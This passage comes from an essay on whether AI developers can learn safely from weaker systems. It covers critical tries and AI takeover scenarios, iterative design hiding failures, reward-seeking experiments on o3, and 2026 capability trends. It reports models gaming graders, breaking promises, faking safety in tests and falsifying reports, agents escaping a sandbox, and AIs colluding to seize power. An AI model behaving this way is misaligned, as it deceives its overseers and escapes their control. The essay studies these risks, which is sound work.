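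*AGI Ruin* explains why a system might become competent without acquiring the goals people want. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a bad goal may produce good behaviour in every training case, so training would not correct it. Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training on them builds general competence. He sees nothing comparable that moves a system's goals towards what people want. Greater competence may also undo earlier training, because a system that reasons well can see that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

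Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games. The systems pursue the objectives their operators describe, let the operators remove them from a game, and learn to give the right answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, a change that Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its improved reasoning carries over to these fields, but its trained acceptance of shutdown does not. The system need not have rewritten itself for this to happen. Soares compares the change to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, who reshaped the world without being able to redesign their own brains.

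If he is right, success with weaker systems is little evidence about how a later, more powerful one will behave. He said in advance that he would not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He might change his mind if there were a proper scientific understanding of intelligence, or if some advances in capability passed without a sharp left turn, though he could not say which advances. He admitted that this was inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

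That makes Soares's claim very hard to test in time, and he leans heavily on a single case, natural selection. As he grants, natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can anticipate the problem and change how they train AI systems. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities. The reviewer traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI systems will work under supervision or on their own, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

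Supervision can correct an AI's goals, because people who check its work and can judge it will correct bad behaviour. If the AI works and learns alone, its mistakes about the world will still lead to failures it can learn from, but its bad goals may not. Soares's claim is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for a chatbot whose every answer somebody reads.

### When a critical try is dangerous

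Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what makes a critical try alarming. Someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, they will not live to learn from the mistake. This is no reason to worry, since the water is almost certainly harmless. People also get some difficult things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after working in safer conditions that were similar enough to justify confidence.

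A critical try is therefore alarming when failure is reasonably likely and people cannot learn enough beforehand from safer cases. Carlsmith adds that the outcome does not always depend on skill. If the way developers train a system never leads it to pretend to be aligned, they can release it safely without having learned how to prevent such pretence. They would still be taking a frightening gamble if they did not know this about their training.

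Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AI systems first have a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people's safety depends on what those systems choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, and people have a better chance of avoiding some than others.

| Kind of advantage | When AIs have it | Can people avoid it? | What would lead to disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI | That one AI tries |
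| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others | The whole group decides to act together |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without a common plan | Harder still, because stopping AIs from coordinating is not enough | All of them seek power at roughly the same time |
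| Long-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it over a long period, even without a common plan | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case | All of them seek power over the period, and people fail to contain them |

Hanson expects competition to keep failures local, which assumes that no AI will be able to take over on its own. Carlsmith thinks people should work to make that assumption true. But they may need powerful AIs to do it, for example to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker. Those defenders and the AIs they restrain might be able to take over together, even though none of them could alone.

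People could reduce this danger by relying more on tools whose behaviour they can verify and on AI that does not pursue goals of its own, and by stopping AIs from communicating unobserved. Carlsmith thinks this last measure may be important for systems only somewhat more capable than people, but expects it to be difficult for much stronger ones. Yudkowsky has less faith that rivalry between AIs would protect people, because he expects superintelligent systems with different goals to bargain with one another and leave humanity out.

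AIs could also take power from people without any bargain. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. But a war or a natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once, and a visible rebellion by one AI might lead others to join in.

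Developers may pass from practice to a critical try without noticing. Carlsmith points out that each AI system in a series might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, with no clear line between those that would fail and those that would succeed. Small steps in capability would then make it harder to tell when the danger began. Getting through one critical try would not end the danger either, since developers might go on to build something more powerful.

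### How much carries over

Many of the researchers who replied to Yudkowsky's essay agreed that a critical try was coming. One of them wrote that the real disagreement was about how much of what developers learn from earlier systems will carry over, and that the essay did not settle it. Lost spacecraft show that careful people can fail when conditions change, but not how much developers will be able to learn about advanced AI beforehand.

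Yudkowsky thinks it would be absurd to claim that the step to superintelligence will involve less change than the step from NASA's laboratories to space. He is probably right, but the size of a change does not settle whether people can prepare for it, since both small and large differences can be fatal or harmless.

Kokotajlo treats being a "first" try as a matter of degree. The first launch into orbit is close to the "first" extreme. A flight to the International Space Station is near the other extreme if the capsule is identical to ten that have already made the trip safely and only the astronauts are new. He expects a critical try with AI to fall well towards the "first" end. The new system may differ from its predecessors in design or training, and it may recognise that it is no longer in a test. It may also change its mind after long discussions with copies of itself bring up arguments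 that never arose in testing.

Very small satellites, known as CubeSats, offer a rough guide to how experience carries over in engineering. Experience helped most when the next satellite closely resembled the last. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the same discussion that about half of the CubeSats launched up to 2009 never made contact or fell silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the engineer attributed mostly to companies launching many copies of one design and to suppliers whose parts had already flown.

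If ordinary over-optimism were the only other problem, Kokotajlo would give people about a two-in-three chance of getting through a single first critical try. He expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of getting through both is about 44%. After allowing for how little people understand AI and how hard companies are racing, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they carry on as planned. He says he has no good quantitative method for this, so the figures mainly reflect how strongly he holds the view.

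He also thinks people can improve the odds. Tests that an AI cannot tell from actual use would make a later try less of a first. Monitoring and several layers of protection would make it less critical, because one failure would no longer be enough to cause disaster. These measures are forms of the deliberate preparation that Christiano favours.

Marks is more hopeful about such preparation. He too thinks that each level of AI capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but he expects work with weaker AIs to reduce that chance substantially. People can use these systems to study alignment and control, and can get them to do useful safety research. How much this helps will depend on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often describes ways for such work to fail but seldom engages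 with the best reasons to expect it to succeed. This is a fair criticism of the 2026 essay, which does not examine the plan to have AI do safety research, but the omission does not show that the plan will work.

One reader compares the gradualist approach to testing nuclear weapons when a bomb of a certain power might ignite the atmosphere. Safely setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, does not show that the full-sized bomb is safe. The smaller explosions make the large one safer only if physicists learn something from them about what causes ignition. Similarly, a series of well-behaved AI systems should reassure gradualists only if developers can explain why the good behaviour should continue.

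Another critic objects to calling the decisive case a first try. General AI systems already exist and are too weak to overpower humanity. The critic argues that developers will have aligned many more of them before building one that could, so "last try" would be a better description. It might not even be humanity's own try, since AI would probably have done much of the research. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the very first general AI had to be safe or everyone would die.

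Earlier attempts to control safer systems do not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns the first system at a dangerous level. If that attempt fails, nobody can make another. The earlier attempts help only as far as their lessons still apply. People who had practised deflecting small asteroids far from Earth could expect the skill to work on a larger one, because both are rocks on predictable paths. An AI that has become able to take over may differ much more from the systems its developers practised on.

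## The case that trial and correction hides the most serious failures

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a sharp difference between safe experiments and the decisive one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks practice can fail even without that difference, because correcting the failures people see may leave or create others they don't see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he grants that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and that this usually works. He thinks humanity will probably survive if it also works for AI, so he looks for ways it could fail. Two well-known ways are that AI capabilities might leap suddenly, or that an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth describes three more that require neither.

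### Problems that the correction hides

Imagine a software executive who pays programmers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The programmers fix some faults, but they also learn to let the software fail without a message. The dashboard looks better while customers have the same trouble as before, and over time the product probably gets worse because nobody sees the remaining faults.

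Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Raters overlook some mistakes, and if they keep overlooking the same kinds, training favours those mistakes. This can happen with a weak model that doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth calls the method uniquely terrible among alignment proposals because it makes problems harder to see.

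GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 only partly supports this argument. Training on users' approval helped cause the flattery but did not hide it for long after release.

Wentworth worries more broadly that a company will see a problem, train the model until the problem no longer shows, and believe it has dealt with the cause. To the objection that firms create incentives like the executive's all the time without killing everyone, he replies that large organisations do hide problems, often until a disaster reveals them, but that it was hard for any disaster to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology.

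### Problems that nobody thinks to look for

Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the plans spread around the world. But the generator can also easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would say so if asked, but nobody thinks to ask, because testing the generator as a power source gives them no reason to.

Developers could train an AI to suggest questions they have missed, but they would still have to judge its answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the strange ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right. To test their claims, he would have to follow instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser that may want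 to harm him. People outside a field often have similar trouble telling its good experts from its bad ones.

Some harms also develop too slowly to show up in a test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage it did to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. People eventually found the problem and removed the lead, so trial and error was slow but still useful. A similar delay would matter more with AI, because developers might build many stronger systems before they recognised the harm.

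### Getting what people measure

For his remaining mechanism, Wentworth quotes Christiano, who is otherwise one of the main defenders of learning from practice. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the one that works. But no quick test measures success at helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on what kind of society he wants and whether she would help create it. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime.

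AI would make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Christiano worried that police would then reduce complaints by suppressing them, and that advisers would merely make investors feel influential. At first, people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system might become too complex for them to correct, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

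Safety research done by AI could also look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares AI work that gets steadily better at appearing good to a Potemkin village, a false front built to impress visitors. Google DeepMind and Anthropic hope AI systems will do much of the safety research for later systems, so they will need a way to tell good research from research that only looks good.

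### Why a good result is ambiguous

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash test cars, learn roughly what would happen on the road, and recall a model if they have missed a fault. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) he gives four reasons why tests of AI are harder to interpret:

- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** An AI may be well behaved or merely good at hiding what it does. Armstrong seemed unusually clean while other cyclists failed drug tests, but investigators later concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career.
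- **The King Lear problem.** An AI may behave well while people have power over it and differently once it has power over them, as two of Lear's daughters did.
- **The lab mice problem.** Researchers may have only weaker systems to study, which do not yet show the behaviour that worries them.
- **The first contact problem.** Methods that work on systems about as capable as people may fail on far more capable ones, whose abilities nobody can foresee.

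Karnofsky's lab mice problem, that early AI systems may be too limited to show the behaviour researchers need to observe, has eased since he wrote. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tests and the company's long-running agent disguised a credential, so researchers now have real misbehaviour to study. His King Lear problem, that an AI's good behaviour under human control may not predict how it behaves once it has power, may have become harder, since some models recognise that they are being tested.

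The Lance Armstrong problem bears most directly on trial and correction. Suppose developers penalise a model every time they catch it lying, and they then catch fewer lies. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that such penalties can teach a model either to be honest or to avoid getting caught. Both lessons reduce the number of lies caught, so developers can't tell from that number which one the model learned. Karnofsky thought that a model that lied only when it expected to escape detection could still be useful if developers audited enough of its real work. But it would have no reason to behave well once it could overpower the auditors.

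Cotra compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser and can't check references, so the only evidence comes from interviews and work trials. Some candidates want to help, some want to please the child in the short term, and some want to steal the money, but all of them may do well in a trial. Developers have some advantages the child lacks, such as being able to run the same model thousands of times and examine part of its internal workings.

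TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a recent benchmark from the security start-up Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several competitors exceeded 10%. The low rates are good news about the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan can detect, but they are weaker evidence about the kinds it can't.

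### How hidden cheating can spread

An example with invented numbers shows how penalties could make matters worse. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at 60% of its tasks, cheats on 30% in ways the grader detects, and cheats on 10% in ways the grader misses. Honest attempts earn full marks half the time, detected cheating earns nothing, and undetected cheating always earns full marks. Each round of training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its average mark.

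| | Honest | Detected cheating | Undetected cheating | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.40 |
| After round 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
| After round 3 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0.79 |

The first round reduces total cheating from 40% to 25%. By the third round, cheating has risen to 57%, although the grader has detected none since the start and the average mark has nearly doubled.

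*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of change with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

Here *T* is how common a trait is, *s* is how strongly each possible answer shows it, and *ω* is the factor by which a round of training changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more than answers without it. In the first round of the example, undetected cheating becomes 2.5 times as common, while the average factor is 1. The covariance is therefore 0.10 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.15, so undetected cheating rises from 10% to 25%.

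A trait can spread without anyone deliberately rewarding it, as long as it occurs in answers that score well. In one set of simulations, researchers kept the rewards fixed and changed only which answers showed the trait. The average reward followed the same path every time even though the trait's path varied, so someone watching only the reward could not have known whether the trait was spreading.

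The invented example also shows when penalties would work. If undetected cheating earned no more than honest work, it would rise to about 14% once the detected kind had gone, and stay there. If auditors caught more than half of it at random and gave it no marks, it would become rarer. But auditors who always missed the same kind of cheating would let that kind spread, which is why Wentworth worries so much about mistakes that people make consistently.

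### What experiments have found

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI or the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model acts just like one that follows the developers' wishes. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

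Researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing code while the developers preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Any difference in how the copies then wrote code showed whose preference mattered more to the model. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might adopt it on the assumption that users shared it.

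The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. They began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward the grader's preferences was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

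The next test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | When it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Developers who tested only under the second belief would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Tests under the first belief showed that the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on the grader. The pattern was similar in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, includes a simpler example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader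 rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose training the researchers knew about. Redwood Research had trained one model to cheat on coding tests, and that training raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and did not test whether penalising misbehaviour makes it hidden. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it predicts will earn reward, which is one of the outcomes Cotra feared, but this may not be the usual outcome. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find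 the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to explain why such traits spread. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which the researchers checked on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework is meant to let developers change the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising its symptoms. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure. In the model, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. Developers often add variety to stop a model from learning too narrow a lesson, so doing this could encourage reward-seeking.

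*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides more direct evidence that failures can spread unnoticed. In four controlled environments, language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. Some shortcuts became more common while the model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved. Some were also harder to remove once learned.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some reason to think that the damage from bad training may be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist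 plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by saying that they would grade it and making a grader clearly visible. If other models are similar, bad training may do little harm in ordinary use, but developers would need to know which situations a model treats as graded.

### Whether developers can find what they have hidden

Wentworth divides possible futures into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. This is a false dichotomy if the same correction can remove some faults and hide others, as in the first round of the invented example. How well trial and error works then depends partly on how well developers find hidden faults, which research can improve.

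Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an attempt by the start-up Goodfire to reduce cheating using signals from inside the model. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles along with a file of answers, which it told them not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalised models when a small detector found signs of cheating in their internal activity. The company says the technique sharply reduces cheating, though Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

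Such detectors reveal some hidden problems, but training against them could favour whatever cheating they miss. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only as a check. That check, like Anthropic's audits, would become less reliable if developers kept retraining a model until it passed.

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Wentworth singles out for criticism, and he takes the danger seriously too. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises lectures in which Christiano said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Christiano now puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and thinks they should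 probably slow down. Someone can therefore believe in learning from weaker systems and still think companies are leaving too little time for it.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, asks whether very careful trial and error could gradually make an AI fully corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown and reports its own faults. He imagines Yunna, an AI about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people working together at high speed. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, but their training examples contain mistakes, so they have only roughly succeeded. However, people can read Yunna's reasoning, specialists study its internal workings, and a wise and cautious person is in charge.

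He thinks it probably could not. He gives a 25% chance that a jump in capability would ruin the project, a 50% chance that deception or hidden problems would, and a 70% chance that confusion about what corrigibility means would. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He is thinking out loud with these figures, and his main point is that the chance is not zero. Cautious people might notice a jump in capability early enough, and a roughly corrigible AI might help them search for its own faults.

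Wentworth objected to that last hope because training rewards Yunna for text that sounds like an honest search of its own mind, whether or not the search took place. Faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms replied with the example of a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations, and each success is some evidence that the student understands. Wentworth answered that people who use something they can observe to measure something they can't usually misunderstand how the two are related and end up measuring something else.

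The experiment on o3 gives some support to both Wentworth and the teacher. As Wentworth would expect, the late checkpoint often kept its promise for a reason that an ordinary test would not have revealed. But the researchers found that reason by changing what the model believed and watching what it did, much as the teacher would. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether this will work on more capable models, which might realise the beliefs were planted and hide their real preferences.

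## Do difficulty and stakes rise in small steps?

Work like the experiment on o3 takes time, and companies keep building more capable models in the meantime. Whether practice can keep up depends on how much changes from one model to the next. Models' abilities may rise smoothly while the difficulty of controlling them, or the harm they could do, rises in jumps.

### Google DeepMind's evidence on capability

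Shah and colleagues make four claims to support approximate continuity, Google DeepMind's assumption that general capabilities won't jump relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort.

One historical argument for small steps is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. This is because researchers divide the work into many smaller problems, and when someone solves one, the others still hold progress back. A search for exceptions found several advances that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but too few to suggest that a jump in AI is likely.

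The second claim is that scores averaged over many tasks rise smoothly. One team predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Another team predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, but its errors were as large as 20 points, which matters to anyone who has to prepare safeguards in advance.

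The third claim is that scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but almost never from the level of random guessing to above 90% in one step. Shah and colleagues found only a few such cases, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems. The two they describe each involved roughly ten times as much computing power or more, an unusually large increase between successive models.

Finally, they claim that the specific arguments for a future jump are weak. The argument they take most seriously is that AI might cross a threshold of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. But other technologies have thresholds too, and their progress seldom jumps.

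### What the 2026 measurements add

METR tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in the original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had by then reached a horizon of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

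Another measure covers pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The better the model predicts, the lower its loss, or log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically give to the correct next piece of text used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

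Google DeepMind's assumption concerns inputs, whereas METR plots progress against dates, so neither result refutes the assumption. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In that case, both the inputs and the results were concentrated in a short period. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but does not rule it out.

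METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Google DeepMind counts such work as research effort, so even this speed-up is compatible with its assumption. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

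People outside an AI company see fewer of its models than its staff do, so they experience larger steps. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data pointed to a lasting acceleration when it included Anthropic's unreleased models. From public models alone, someone could argue that progress had continued at its old rate except for one leap at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

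Mythos Preview is a useful test of how large a surprise can be. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 benchmarks and puts the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of known software flaws. It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

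By Google DeepMind's standards for tolerable surprises, this surprise was fairly narrow but large. Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code they like, which earlier models could rarely do. Weakness in other skills did not obviously limit the danger, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, where such weakness should matter most. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. So the 2026 evidence mostly fits continuity, but it includes a surprise big enough to upset a company's plans.

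### Continuous progress can still be fast

AI progress can be smooth and still be too fast for developers to keep up with. Suppose developers need *t* months to notice a fault, find its cause, correct it and check the correction. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models by then will have a horizon 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as the models that had the fault.

| Time needed to apply a lesson | Growth in horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Growth in horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
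|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |

Whether a step is small depends on how fast people learn as well as on how fast models improve. A company that can withdraw a faulty model within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, hardly needs to worry about models improving in the meantime. But some lessons require new research, a new law or a change of habits across an industry. If such a lesson takes a year to learn, people will apply it to systems with ten times the time horizon of those it came from.

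Google DeepMind hopes that AI will shorten the delay by doing safety research. OpenAI also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but Pachocki thinks progress in these areas is unlikely to keep up with pretraining at its full potential speed. One reason for doubt is that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Much safety research depends on judgement, so AI may speed up work on capabilities first.

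Time horizon is only a stand-in for the difficulty of control. A model with ten times the horizon takes more actions between human checks, but it isn't necessarily ten times harder to control. Difficulty also depends on what the model is trying to do and how well people can follow its work.

Time horizon has weaknesses even as a measure of capability. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated how long the rest would take. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three of four measures, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his argument. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed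 an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of a few hours on real work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks.

A shorter horizon does not by itself give people more time to learn. If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of METR's figure, it would still double every 3.6 months, and the table would stay the same. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than METR's, which widens the gap. If he is right, people have more time than the table suggests. But OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the same class of tasks in March, so even on real work their success rate doubled in seven months.

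### How a new kind of failure becomes possible

A smooth rise in ability can make a new kind of failure possible quite suddenly. For example, an attack on a computer network might take 20 steps in a row, where the model has the same independent chance of success at each step and one failure ends the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
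| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A measure of single steps would show steady improvement, while a count of successful attacks would stay near zero and then rise sharply. Some researchers argue that apparent leaps in ability are mostly artefacts of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. Shah and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often the one people care about. A victim cares whether the attack worked, and an attack that got through 15 of 20 steps may have done little harm. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed every time.

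Developers who measure each step can see this kind of threshold approaching, and a success rate of 12% is itself a warning. That warning is more useful the longer the rate takes to reach 82%.

Other thresholds depend on whether a model can overcome a particular obstacle. When OpenAI's long-running agent got out of a sandbox that had stopped earlier models, a moderate increase in skill and persistence was enough to cause a new kind of incident.

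A threshold is hard to prepare for when nobody knows where it lies. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation when their loss fell to about 0.99, could reason productively in writing at about 0.91, and began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI could not have said in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

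Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the pace before February 2026, but takes less than five months at the pace since then. He also expects the curve to flatten as loss approaches its unknown minimum, with smaller improvements in loss bringing larger gains in intelligence. Progress could then look slower on the chart while the steps in intelligence were getting bigger.

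This is a problem for Google DeepMind's plan to prepare for dangerous abilities before they appear. Continuity helps a company forecast its next model's general capability, but the company also needs to know which particular abilities the model will have to strengthen the right defence in time.

### Stakes depend on what people allow

The harm an AI can do depends partly on what people give it access to and how long they let it work unsupervised. The same model can do little damage in a closed test environment, more with a company's passwords, and much more if millions of strangers can use it. People can therefore raise the stakes in stages even after a jump in ability. This works only while the restrictions hold, since an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could take access that nobody gave it.

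Anthropic took a staged approach to releasing Mythos Preview. In a report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. In April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme that let them look for flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to test and improve new safeguards on a Claude Opus model, which posed less risk, before offering models like Mythos more widely.

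Anthropic then extended the programme to organisations whose software many others rely on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

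The restricted stage seems to have been useful. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Part of the increase probably came from heavier spending on the search, since Project Glasswing involved up to $100 million in credits for using the model, but the organisations could now fix the flaws they found.

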